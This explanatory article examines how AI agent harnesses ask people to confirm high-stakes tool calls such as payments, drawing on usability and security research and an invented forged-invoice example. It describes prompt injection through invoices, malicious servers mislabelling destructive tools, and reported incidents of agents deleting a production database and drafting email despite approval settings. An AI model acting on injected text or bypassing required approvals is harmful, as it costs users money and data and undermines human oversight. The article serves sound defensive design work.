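# Context-Specific Human Confirmation for High-Stakes AI Agent Actions

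## Confirmation requests and ordinary permission dialogs

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task, such as booking a trip, tidying a folder or paying a bill. Some actions can spend money or destroy data, so developers make the agent stop at certain points until a person decides whether to allow the next action. In context-specific confirmation, the person sees the action's details and likely effects, then approves or rejects that action alone.

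The model produces text and cannot directly access a bank account or a disk. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request to run one operation. The call consists of a tool name and its arguments (the values that fill in the details, such as an amount and an account number). The harness, the ordinary software around the model, receives the call and runs, pauses or refuses it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents in much the same way, as language models combined with non-AI components that execute external tools. Because the harness runs the calls, it can pause one whether or not the model behaves well.

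Agents also read material their users did not write, such as web pages, emails and invoices. The model receives all of it as text, as it does the user's instructions, and Michael and Roesner call the resulting confusion of instructions with data unavoidable. Prompt injection is text in such material that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. A human clerk who finds the line "send payment to the account below" in a PDF would treat it as a claim by whoever wrote the PDF, but an agent may act on it. An agent can also act wrongly without an attacker, because the model can make up a detail.

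Most tool calls should run without interruption. Reading a file changes nothing, and few people would put up with approving every search of their inbox. A high-stakes call is one whose effects are costly, hard to undo, or fall on other people. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by reversibility (whether anyone can undo them) and impact (how much damage they do if they are wrong). Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers on the company's cloud platform, gives payments, deletions and external communications as examples. *Options, Not Clicks*, a 2026 proposal for controlling what agents may do, reports that a coding agent in the editor Cursor deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single request, with no confirmation prompt.

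An agent may have reason to ask for confirmation even when the stakes are low. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) proposes a second model that lets each call run, refers it to a person or refuses it. Its written criteria include calls with a missing safety-critical detail and calls where it is unclear who authorised the action. This test is wider than "high-stakes", and the two are worth keeping separate because authority can be unclear for a minor, reversible action and clear for a ruinous one.

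### The Northfield invoice

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A user tells an agent, "Pay the outstanding invoice from Northfield Supplies." The agent finds an invoice for €4,870 and proposes a bank transfer. The account on the invoice differs from the one used for the last six payments, and the bank cannot recall the transfer once it is sent.

None of this proves fraud, because suppliers do change banks. But a forged invoice would look the same, and the agent would be following its instruction in either case: the user did ask it to pay Northfield, and did not mention an account. The harness could put the matter to the user like this:

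> Allow the assistant to use payments.transfer?

It could also put it like this:

> Pay €4,870 to Northfield Supplies? The account is different from the one used for your last six payments, and the bank cannot recall the transfer.

A user who reads the first prompt learns that the assistant is about to use the payment tool. They knew that already, having just asked for a payment. "Yes" is the natural answer, and if the account belongs to a thief it is also the answer that loses the money. The second prompt gives the user something to check, perhaps by ringing Northfield on a number from an older invoice. (One sentence is close to the minimum; a full request has room for more.)

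The first prompt is a permission dialog, a question about whether software may use a capability, in wording that changes little with the situation. The second is a confirmation request, which shows a person the details and effects of one proposed action to approve or reject before it runs.

A harness already has most of the information it needs to write a more specific confirmation request. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a design for personal agents in which the software pauses before a tool call and sends the user the tool name, the proposed arguments and the reason for the call. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, documents a similar arrangement for programmers who build on its agent software. The programmer writes a function that receives the tool name and arguments, and the call waits, indefinitely if necessary, until the function returns an answer. The programmer therefore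 decides what appears on the screen. If a user sees only "Allow the assistant to use payments.transfer?", the amount and the account number were available, and somebody chose to leave them out.

### Clarifying questions and logins

Agents stop for other reasons too, and some of the questions they ask look like confirmation requests. If Northfield had two unpaid invoices, the agent might ask a clarifying question to find out which one the user meant. *SemaClaw* distinguishes clarifying questions, which an agent asks when it lacks information, from permission requests, which it makes when it lacks consent.

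In Anthropic's software, clarifying questions and approval requests pass through the same function, but the answer to a clarifying question goes back to the model as further input, whereas refusing a tool call stops it. A clarifying question is also asked only if the model detects a gap. The approval step runs because no earlier rule has cleared the tool, whether or not the model has detected anything odd. In the invoice example, "Has Northfield changed its bank?" is a useful question but a poor safeguard, because a user who replies "I think so" has supplied information and has not yet agreed to send €4,870.

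A login establishes who the user is. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), on a platform for scientific computing, distinguishes identity, which links an agent's actions to a user, from authorization, which determines which of those actions the agent may take on its own. Under the platform's "approve" setting, a researcher who has signed in must still confirm every workflow that the agent submits. A password or fingerprint check at the moment of the Northfield payment would show that the right person was present but would not reveal the wrong account number. A banking app that displays the payee and amount above the fingerprint button checks the user's identity and also asks for confirmation, because the user can see which payment they are approving.

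### Request and dialog compared

The permission dialog comes from phones and browsers, where it is useful. Google's *Android permissions*, a guide for app designers, describes apps that request access to information or to device capabilities such as the camera. W3C (2022), the consortium that writes web standards, has a similar concept for browsers called a "powerful feature", which a site can use only after the user gives express permission. In the invoice example, a permission dialog and a confirmation request would differ on five points.

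| | Permission dialog | Confirmation request |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | Use of the payment tool | One transfer of €4,870 to one account |
| When | Before the assistant first uses the tool | After the agent has proposed this transfer and before it runs |
| In what words | The same for any payee and any sum | Written for this transfer |
| How far a "yes" reaches | Later transfers too, until the permission ends | This transfer only |
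| What the person needs to know | Whether the assistant should be able to make payments | Whether Northfield really has a new account |

The last row explains most of the problem. A user can answer the dialog correctly, because they want an assistant that pays bills, and still lose the money. Reading the dialog more carefully would not help, because it leaves out the fact that matters.

Like a confirmation request, a phone app's permission dialog may appear just when the app needs access, such as when the user goes to take a picture. Unlike a confirmation, the user's answer can also cover later uses. W3C specifies that once a site's permission state is "granted", the site can use the feature, possibly without the browser asking again. Every such permission has a lifetime, which can be a set time, until a tab closes, or indefinite (W3C, 2024).

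Dialogs can be narrower than that. Since Android 11, Google has offered "Only this time" for location, microphone and camera, though the user still grants temporary use of the camera rather than approving a particular photograph. Developers can also provide some context before the dialog appears. Google's *Request runtime permissions* tells them to show a separate screen before the system prompt, explaining what data the app is trying to access and how the user benefits. That explanation describes a kind of data and a benefit, but not an unusual detail of a particular request, such as a changed account.

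Blanket permission is mostly good enough for a camera, because one video call uses it much like the next. The effects of a tool call depend far more on its arguments. The same payment tool can send €12 to someone's landlord of ten years or €4,870 to a stranger, and permission to use the tool covers both. *Options, Not Clicks* gives an email example in which a user who picks "Always Allow" for a mail tool has, in the worst case, authorised all future messages, to any recipient and with any attachment.

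Permission dialogs are still useful for agents. Someone who never wants an assistant to move money can settle the matter by refusing the payment tool once. Problems arise when users are asked to approve the tool instead of the specific transfer.

### The working parts of an approval

Some products mix features from both columns of the table. An agent may stop before every call, as a confirmation request requires, but show so little that the user learns nothing about the call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) provides terms for describing such mixtures. It surveys 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, up to April 2026, and categorizes the ways people take part in an agent's security decisions. One category, runtime approval, covers mechanisms that pause the agent and leave a decision to a person.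 The survey found it in 15 of the 21 products, 4 of the 26 plugins and only 5 of the 59 papers.

Two researchers independently coded a random fifth of the papers and systems and reconciled their categories; one then coded the rest, with spot checks by the other. For the products, they relied on public sources such as documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so the counts reflect what vendors say they ship, and a product can behave differently in use. When Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although drafts were set to "Needs approval". They reproduced the result at least three times. Wang and colleagues also argue that agents cannot do without human judgement, and they treat the vendors' convergence on approvals as support. Approvals appear in fifteen products, several of them from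 the same companies, but this is weak evidence that they protect anyone. The breakdown of approvals into six dimensions is useful whether or not the argument succeeds.

The first dimension is the *object*, the thing the person is asked to allow. Usually it is a single command or call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, asks the user to approve shell commands one at a time. Devin, another coding agent, seeks approval for a plan and later for the finished code. Codex and Gemini CLI, coding agents from OpenAI and Google, can ask for wider access than they started with, which is effectively a permission dialog. So "runtime approval", as Wang and colleagues use the term, covers both columns of the table. In the Northfield case, the object has to be the transfer, because a user who approved a plan ("find the invoice, then pay it") would have agreed to the payment before the agent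 had opened the invoice.

*Granularity* is how much one decision covers, which may be a command, a tool, a plan, a whole session, or an amount that shifts with the estimated risk. It can differ from the object. For example, a prompt may display one transfer above a button that approves every transfer for the rest of the session.

The *trigger* is the condition that makes the system pause. Some systems stop before every action. Others stop when a call would leave the sandbox (a closed-off area where the agent may act freely), when it matches a list of dangerous patterns, when its estimated risk passes a threshold, or when one of the user's own rules applies. Microsoft's agent framework also supports pausing when the agent's confidence is low. That trigger could easily miss the Northfield payment, because the agent has an invoice, a sum and an account number, and the task looks complete.

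The *response options* are, at a minimum, yes and no. The most common addition is a way to save the answer for the session or permanently. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and Anthropic's software both let the user edit the call before approving it. Anthropic's software also passes the reason for a refusal back to the model. If Northfield turned out not to have moved, the user could edit the invoice payment to restore the old account number and then approve it.

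Memory also belongs to the fifth dimension, *fatigue mitigation*, which covers whatever the system does to interrupt people less often. People answer prompts less carefully as the prompts multiply, and a familiar symptom of this approval fatigue is approving generic prompts unread. To reduce interruptions, products remember answers, let everything inside the sandbox run, ask about plans instead of steps, or offer a mode with no questions at all. Wang and colleagues call remembered answers the most common measure and the worst for security over time, because each "always allow" adds to what the agent may do unasked. A user who had clicked it on one of the six routine payments to Northfield would never be asked about the seventh.

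The sixth dimension is the *information shown*. Wang and colleagues place ChatGPT's Actions feature and the default setting of Manus, a general-purpose agent, at the low end, where the prompt amounts to "Allow this action?" with no context. The higher levels are the raw command text, the command with an explanation of its risk, a line-by-line view of changes to a file, an outline of the plan, and an expandable summary.

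Cloudflare advises developers to show exactly what the action will do, including all arguments. This is necessary for the invoice but not sufficient, because hardly anyone knows a supplier's account number by heart. The arguments include the new account number, but the call contains no comparison with the last six payments. The system has to look up the payment history and show the old and new account numbers side by side. Few products do anything close to this for single actions. In the survey, the most detailed presentations are for file edits and plans, while the typical prompt for a single command shows the raw command on one line.

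## How people respond to approval prompts

Showing people the right details only helps if they read and understand them. Researchers measured both for phone permissions and browser warnings years before AI agents could make payments, and more recently they have studied how developers respond to coding agents' prompts. Researchers often give two explanations for careless approval. People may stop reading because the prompts keep coming, or because the prompts contain nothing they can use. The evidence for each explanation matters because the first is a reason to show fewer prompts and the second is a reason to make them more informative.

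### Phone permissions and browser warnings

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior*, studied whether users looked at the list. Of 308 users recruited through adverts inside Android apps, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Because people may overstate their caution in surveys, the researchers also watched 25 Android users in a coffee shop install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. They excluded one person who had never installed an app unaided. Of the other 24, four looked at the permissions, ten did not look but knew the list was there, and ten had never noticed it.

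Three of the ten participants who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps displayed such a list at the time, and one participant had gradually become less concerned about location access because so many apps asked for it. This sounds like approval fatigue, although a few people's recollections are weak evidence. Fatigue also cannot explain the behavior of the ten participants who had never noticed the page, because they could not have tired of reading it.

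Reading the permission list would not have helped most people much. In the survey, 302 respondents each answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only eight got all three right. An answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones to count as right, and 53% of answers contained at least one correct option. Some of the mistakes probably came from the layout. Android displayed the permission to make phone calls in smaller type under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents correctly chose "Place phone calls", but 32% thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect that people relied on the heading and guessed the rest.

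A fifth of the coffee-shop participants could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

Browser warnings did much better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how users responded to 25.4 million real warnings, mostly in May and June 2013, using statistics that Firefox and Chrome collect from participating users. The warnings filled the page and came in three kinds. Malware warnings were for sites that could infect the computer, phishing warnings were for sites that impersonate others to steal passwords, and SSL warnings appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity from its security certificate. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

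| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users therefore heeded five of the six warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had found that users heeded warnings less often. Dhamija and colleagues, for example, reported in 2006 that 15 of their 22 participants quickly clicked through a certificate warning without reading it. Akhawe and Felt explain the difference by noting that browser makers had since replaced many small dialogs with full-page warnings, and that people behave differently in a laboratory. In a study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

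Warning design also made a difference within a single laboratory study. Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people and recorded how those who saw a browser warning responded. In these small groups, nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning fell for the attack, compared with 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and 90% of those who saw an Internet Explorer warning that left the page usable.

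Chrome's SSL warning, which most people ignored, is probably the closest of the six to an agent's approval prompt. Malware and phishing warnings are almost always right, so the user should nearly always stop. SSL warnings are often false alarms caused by badly configured websites. Chrome repeated them at every visit, whereas Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted a site. An agent's prompt likewise interrupts a task the user requested, and "yes" is usually the correct answer, as it was each time for a user who has approved six genuine payments to Northfield.

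Chrome's figures offer some support for fatigue. The most common certificate problem, an issuer the browser did not recognise, accounted for 56% of its SSL warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of those. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4% of those. Users also clicked through about half of the warnings for the more common problem within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

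Another explanation for that gap is that the warnings contained different information. A certificate usually expires on a site that worked before, so the warning may surprise people. Chrome put the specific error in the main text, where people could react to it. Firefox put it behind a "Technical Details" link, which nobody in the sample opened, and in a second dialog that appeared after the user had begun to add an exception. In that dialog, the confirmation rate stayed between about 80% and 88% for all the common errors. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who reached the second dialog was already inclined to proceed, but it suggests that a detail is most useful when people see it before they decide.

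The figures for both browsers are observational. The browsers may have had different kinds of users. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright where Firefox let people choose, and that difference in blocking could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between their SSL rates.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. In a 2015 study using fMRI, a scan that tracks brain activity through blood flow, Anderson, Vance and colleagues reported less habituation to "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites the work as evidence that repeated warnings receive less attention over time. Falling attention on a scan is not enough to establish that people then make worse decisions.

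Habituation looks less dominant in the field. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about why they heeded or ignored real warnings as they encountered them. They gave many reasons, which varied with the context, and no single failure, such as habituation, accounted for most bad decisions. According to the abstract, better warning design had also raised the share of people who complied. This is good evidence that people don't inevitably tune out every security message, but it is weaker evidence about agents, because few people see browser warnings as often as a busy coding agent asks for approval.

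### A survey of developers who use coding agents

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Half used coding agents every day, and most used several. The researchers listed seven types of action, including reading secret files, changing production settings and running destructive commands, and asked how often the developers approved each type without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type.

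That figure includes anyone who reported the habit for at least one of seven types of action, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The shares for individual types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Developers evidently distinguish somewhat between more and less sensitive actions. But a fifth often let an agent read passwords and keys without looking closely at the request, and they can't undo the damage from a leaked password by deleting code.

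Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not always review its actions carefully. Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.42, so careful reviewers' odds of approving this way could be less than half those of the others, or about 40% higher.

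A reviewer can take as long as necessary over finished code and come back to it later. When an approval prompt arrives mid-task, the developer has to predict the effect of an action that has not happened yet, and that effect may never appear in the code. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed in a file) were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. However, they found a significant relationship in only six of the 76 pairings they tested between a review practice and an action type. One of the six went the other way, as developers who consulted documentation were more likely to approve the reading of secrets without close review.

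Developers who knew about the dangers reported less careful review. Of the 147 who were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such awareness. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they were recruited. The odds were still about 2.8 times as high among aware developers, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.8. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven action types.

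A single survey cannot show that warning people about incidents makes them careless, because it cannot establish which came first. Some developers may also pay attention by watching the agent work and stopping it when something looks wrong. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they did this, and usage data from Anthropic suggest that experienced users of Claude Code both approve more automatically and interrupt more often. Watching can work well for a slow edit to a file, but a bank transfer may finish before anyone can intervene.

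Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not compensate for it when approving actions. Greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 pairings of a development activity with an action type, and with greater use of safeguards in none of 110 pairings. Developers with the most autonomous agents may therefore review approval prompts the least closely.

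These figures are self-reported. Respondents may misremember, and some may be reluctant to admit approving things unread, which would make the true figures higher. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a paid survey service, so the sample does not represent developers in general. They also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, 251 of them because the respondent finished suspiciously fast, and acknowledge that they may have thrown out some valid answers and kept some fraudulent ones.

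The survey question is also hard to interpret, because approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be reasonable. The survey did not record whether respondents had approved some commands in advance or how many prompts each person received. Wu and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether scrutiny falls as the number of requests in a session grows, and whether previewing an action's effects leads to better decisions or only more confident ones. The survey is decent evidence that many developers approve actions without much thought, but it doesn't show whether the number of prompts or their content is the cause.

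### Approvals in reports of damaged and leaked files

Studies of attention provide little evidence about what happens after a bad approval. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults. The reports covered 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated impact.

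The researchers assigned causes to the model, the harness and the user, and one report could have several causes. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports (36%). Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports and an uninformative prompt in 31, and some reports involved both. Harness failures (218 reports) and model failures (168) were more common than user review failures.

In the automatic-approval cases, users had turned on a setting popularly called "YOLO mode", which lets the agent do everything without asking, so there were no prompts to misread. Zhong and colleagues say that users accept this risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. If they are right, a study that only measures how carefully people answer prompts will miss the worst effect of asking too often, which is that people turn the prompts off.

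The counts don't show how often approvals fail, because people write public reports when something goes wrong and rarely when a prompt saves their files. The number of uneventful sessions is unknown. The labels also involved some judgement. The researchers manually analysed 100 reports to define the categories, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. They conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts "drive users to always allow". That is plausible and fits the reports, but counting causes among reported failures doesn't test it.

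The 31 cases of uninformative prompts raise a problem that more careful reading would not fix. One concerned this command:

> python3 setup.py

The command runs the Python program in a file called setup.py. Developers routinely run commands like it to install software, and a prompt that displays it shows the whole command. But the effects depend on what is inside the file. The program might install a harmless library or delete the user's documents, and the prompt would be identical in either case, so even a careful reader couldn't tell from it which would happen.

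The common advice to show users exactly what they are approving has a serious limitation. When a command runs other code, the exact call contains little more than a file name. A bank transfer is easier to show because the exact call includes the amount and the destination account.

Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for approval of a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also offered "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The sed -i command edits files in place, so a user who wanted one word changed could end up allowing other edits without being asked again.

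Zhong and colleagues propose to solve this by looking at what commands do instead of the commands themselves. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the computer's files. It holds the agent's changes in a temporary layer, where the user can inspect them before making them permanent, and it interrupts when a program tries to access something sensitive. Suppose an agent builds a project that contains a malicious component. An ordinary prompt would ask whether to run "cargo build", a routine command for building software. YoloFS lets the command start, then asks whether it may read the user's private SSH key (a file that gives access to other computers). Most developers would know that building a program should not require access to the key.

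In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS detected and undid the damage in eight. The changes in the other three looked consistent with the task, but they stayed in the temporary layer, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer user interactions than the baseline and matched its 99% success rate. These results are encouraging for file changes, but they still depend on the user paying attention at the final review. The method does not work for the Northfield invoice, because a temporary layer cannot hold a payment that has already left the bank.

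### Measures that slow people down

If people approve too quickly, a designer might try to make approval harder. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising automated systems gradually erodes the attention and skill that supervision requires. They call for deliberately adding "strategic friction" to counteract this, and propose several measures but do not test them.

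A reasoning probe asks the person to explain their approval at a high-stakes moment. One example from the paper is "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For the Northfield payment, an honest answer would be "that this account belongs to Northfield", which is what the user needs to check. A less conscientious user could type "it's fine" and carry on. The probe can prompt someone to think, but the harness would have trouble distinguishing a considered answer from an empty one.

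Another measure has people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. It is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to agree with a suggestion seen before forming an opinion. In our example, the user might have to enter Northfield's account number from an older invoice before the harness reveals the agent's proposed number. If the numbers differ, the problem is hard to miss. Copying the proposed number from the screen would achieve much less, because a thief's account number is as easy to copy as the right one. Finding an old invoice takes effort, which is reasonable for an irreversible payment of €4,870 but too much to ask for a €12 subscription.

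Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI. A user who finds approval prompts irritating may switch to a product with fewer of them, or turn on automatic approval and lose the protection altogether.

Indirect evidence from browser warnings suggests that simpler kinds of friction, such as extra clicks, do little to deter people. Chrome required two clicks to bypass a malware or phishing warning and Firefox required one, yet Chrome's users bypassed them more often. On Firefox's SSL warning, 84% of people who made the first two clicks also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may make a single decision when they see a warning, after which further clicks are a chore. They did not design the study to test this, and a sufficiently difficult obstacle might still deter people, but a second "Are you sure?"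 box seems unlikely to help much.

Another option is a compulsory delay before users can approve an action. Among Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took up to 3.5 seconds. This doesn't show that making everyone wait would make them more careful, because people could just as well take longer when they already have doubts. A three-second delay on each of 200 prompts would also add ten minutes to a session, nearly all of it spent waiting to approve harmless actions. It would make more sense to reserve the delay for a few high-stakes calls.

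Changing a prompt's appearance takes little of the user's time, and the brain-imaging work by Anderson, Vance and colleagues supports the idea that it reduces habituation. But it adds no information, so "Allow the assistant to use payments.transfer?" is no more helpful in a new colour. It may also weaken security, since people used to prompts that look different each time could find it harder to spot a fake.

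Highlighting a particular field is more promising because it can direct attention to the fact that matters. The difference between Chrome, which put the certificate error in the main text, and Firefox, which made it less prominent, gives some support for this. But highlighting the wrong thing can mislead people. In the Android study, the most prominent text on the permissions page seems to have misled many people about what an app could do. Highlighting the amount of the Northfield payment wouldn't help either, because the amount is correct. The harness has to detect that the account is the unusual part before it can draw attention to it.

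These measures are all meant to make people pay attention, and organisations may also want to know whether they work. Organisations cannot learn this from an approval log, because a careful "yes" and a careless one look the same in it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant, or whether people spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, different duties or further training.

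The paper describes several drawbacks of this kind of monitoring. It is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data for performance reviews. People may also learn to satisfy the measurement, for example by leaving a prompt open for 30 seconds while they check their email. Planted errors test attention more directly, but they take up the reviewer's time and add more prompts. In a payment system, the harness would also have to make sure that a fake invoice is never paid, even if a distracted employee approves it.

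## Choosing which tool calls need a confirmation

Some people turn off confirmation prompts when there are too many, so a harness has to pick out the few calls where a person's answer could prevent real damage. This requires criteria for what makes a call risky and a way to apply them to each proposed call before it runs.

### What makes a call risky

Reversibility is the most obvious criterion, and it comes in degrees. A user might restore a deleted folder from a backup in a minute or have to spend a week rebuilding it. It is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. Few people would want to confirm a one-word "Thanks!" to a colleague, even though it can't be unsent.

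*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025) describes an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code, and asks its user to approve risky steps. Twelve people tried it on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six said the agent didn't need approval to add an item to the shopping cart, because they saw little risk, while four specifically endorsed approvals for payments. Two preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary. The sample is too small to establish what most users want, but the distinction is sensible because removing an item from a cart is easier than reversing a payment.

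Effects on other people need separate attention because the person who answers the confirmation prompt may not be the one harmed. The same calendar tool can move a private reminder or a meeting with 40 guests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) labels tools by "externality", meaning whether an action affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world.

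Yan labels the sensitivity of data separately from the type of action, because a call can be harmless by one measure and serious by the other. Reading a bank record changes nothing, but it gives the agent financial information that a later call could send elsewhere. The sensitive categories are health, credentials and identity, finances, location and personal communications. Developers seem to see the difference too, since they reported approving requests without close review less often when the request was to read secrets.

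A tool call can also be risky because it goes beyond what the user's task called for, which is known as overreach. In one of Yan's examples, an agent reads the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget, although the assigned task never authorised this. Such an action may be useful, which makes it easy to approve without much thought. A call that is part of the task may still need confirmation if the user prefers to be asked. If a user requests a ride to the airport, paying for it is part of the task, but the user may still want to see the price first.

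The Northfield payment fits the task exactly, but it is irreversible, fairly large and goes to someone else, so it meets three of the criteria for asking. The previous six payments met the same three. If the harness asks about all seven, the user will have approved six by the time this one arrives and may have learned to expect that the answer is always yes.

### The tool, its arguments and the situation

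A harness can choose which calls need confirmation based on the tool alone, on the tool and its arguments, or on these plus facts outside the call, such as earlier payments and the user's original request.

| What the harness examines | What it can tell about the Northfield payment | Does this payment stand out from the last six? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | payments.transfer can send money that the bank cannot recall | No |
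| The arguments | €4,870 will go to Northfield Supplies at a certain account number | No, if the earlier sums were similar |
| The situation | The user has never paid this account, though they have paid Northfield six times | Yes |

The harness can compare the new account number with the old one without a language model, by querying the payment history to check whether the user has paid this account before. This only works if the harness has access to the history and somebody has thought to write the query.

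A model can help with facts that are harder to look up. It might flag that the request to change accounts came from an email and that the user never mentioned it. But the model may read the same forged invoice that misled the agent, and a forger can write text that misleads both. For the account number, the database query is safer and takes less compute.

### Labels and rules

The simplest mechanism is a fixed label on each tool. Many agents access their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. A service that offers tools over MCP runs a server, and the harness fetches a list of tools from it, with each tool's name, description and expected arguments.

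The protocol's 2025 specification also lets the server attach annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour. Four of them concern risk:

- *readOnlyHint*: the tool does not change anything.
- *destructiveHint*: the tool may delete or overwrite things, as opposed to only adding them.
- *idempotentHint*: calling the tool again with the same arguments has no further effect.
- *openWorldHint*: the tool deals with outside parties, as a web search does, and is not confined to a closed system.

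If a server provides no annotations, the harness should assume by default that the tool can change or destroy things, has a further effect when repeated, and reaches the outside world. When annotations are provided, a harness could use them to run read-only tools freely and stop destructive ones.

None of the four hints covers money, sensitive data or whether anyone can undo the action, so they are a poor fit for payments. A developer could in good faith mark payments.transfer as non-destructive, since a transfer adds a transaction and overwrites nothing. A harness that required confirmation only for tools marked destructive could therefore send the €4,870 without asking the user.

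The annotations also come from whoever runs the server. The specification tells harness developers to trust annotations only from servers they trust, because a malicious server can mark a file-deletion tool as read-only. Similarly, Yan points out that no central authority verifies tool names and descriptions. An organisation can avoid this problem by writing labels for its own tools, but it has to update them when the tools change.

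Rules on arguments are more precise. According to Yan, the rules in Claude Code can cover particular commands, file paths, web domains and selected inputs, and a research system called Progent generates rules over tools and their arguments. A payment rule might allow transfers under €50 and require confirmation for the rest. The user would not have to confirm a €12 subscription, but the rule would treat every payment to Northfield alike. A rule that allows transfers only to a list of known accounts would stop the seventh payment. It works because the list records facts about the situation, and it stays useful only while someone adds genuine new accounts and keeps forged ones out.

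When several rules apply to one call, the order in which they are checked can determine whether a person reviews it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends checking for prohibitions first, then for permissions, and sending the remaining calls to a person. This is a reasonable default because a person reviews the unfamiliar cases. But if the user has a rule allowing payments.transfer, the Northfield payment never reaches a person, even if the account looks odd. Yan's software instead applies the most restrictive matching rule, so a rule to ask about new accounts would override general permission to pay. It also asks the user when no rule matches or when the labelling fails.

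### Magentic-UI's action guard

Magentic-UI combines fixed labels with a model's judgement, in a component called the action guard. The process has four steps:

1. An agent proposes an action, such as clicking a button on a web page.
2. The guard looks up a label that the developer gave to that type of action. The label is "always irreversible" (uploading a file, for example), "maybe irreversible" (clicking a button) or "never irreversible" (scrolling).
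3. If the label is "never", the action runs. If it is "always", the guard asks the user. If it is "maybe", the guard sends the proposed action and the history of the session to a language model, which answers only yes or no to whether the action needs approval.
4. After a "no" from the model, the action runs. After a "yes", the user approves or rejects it.

The "maybe" label exists because the same tool can have very different effects. A click on a web page, for example, might open a menu or buy a plane ticket. With the fixed labels, the model doesn't have to judge the easy cases, which saves time and removes some opportunities for error.

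Under its instructions, the model must require the user's approval for any action that could affect the user's safety or security, would be hard to undo, affects privacy, data or the state of the system, or affects other people. It should also require approval when it is unsure. The instructions list submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase as actions that need approval, and an ordinary search query as one that doesn't.

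The examples are not entirely consistent. They list writing code that creates files "that were not approved" as needing approval, but they also list creating or opening files as not needing it. A person might work out what the developers meant, but a model could plausibly classify the action either way, and that classification determines whether the user sees a confirmation request.

For the Northfield invoice, the click on the bank's "Pay" button would go to the model, which should return "yes" because of the example about purchases. The guard would probably stop the payment, but it would do the same for any purchase. The four questions don't cover whether an action is unusual or whether it fits the task. Even if the model noticed the new account in the history, the user would not learn about it from a bare "yes". If the judge also returned its reason, the harness could include it in the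 confirmation request.

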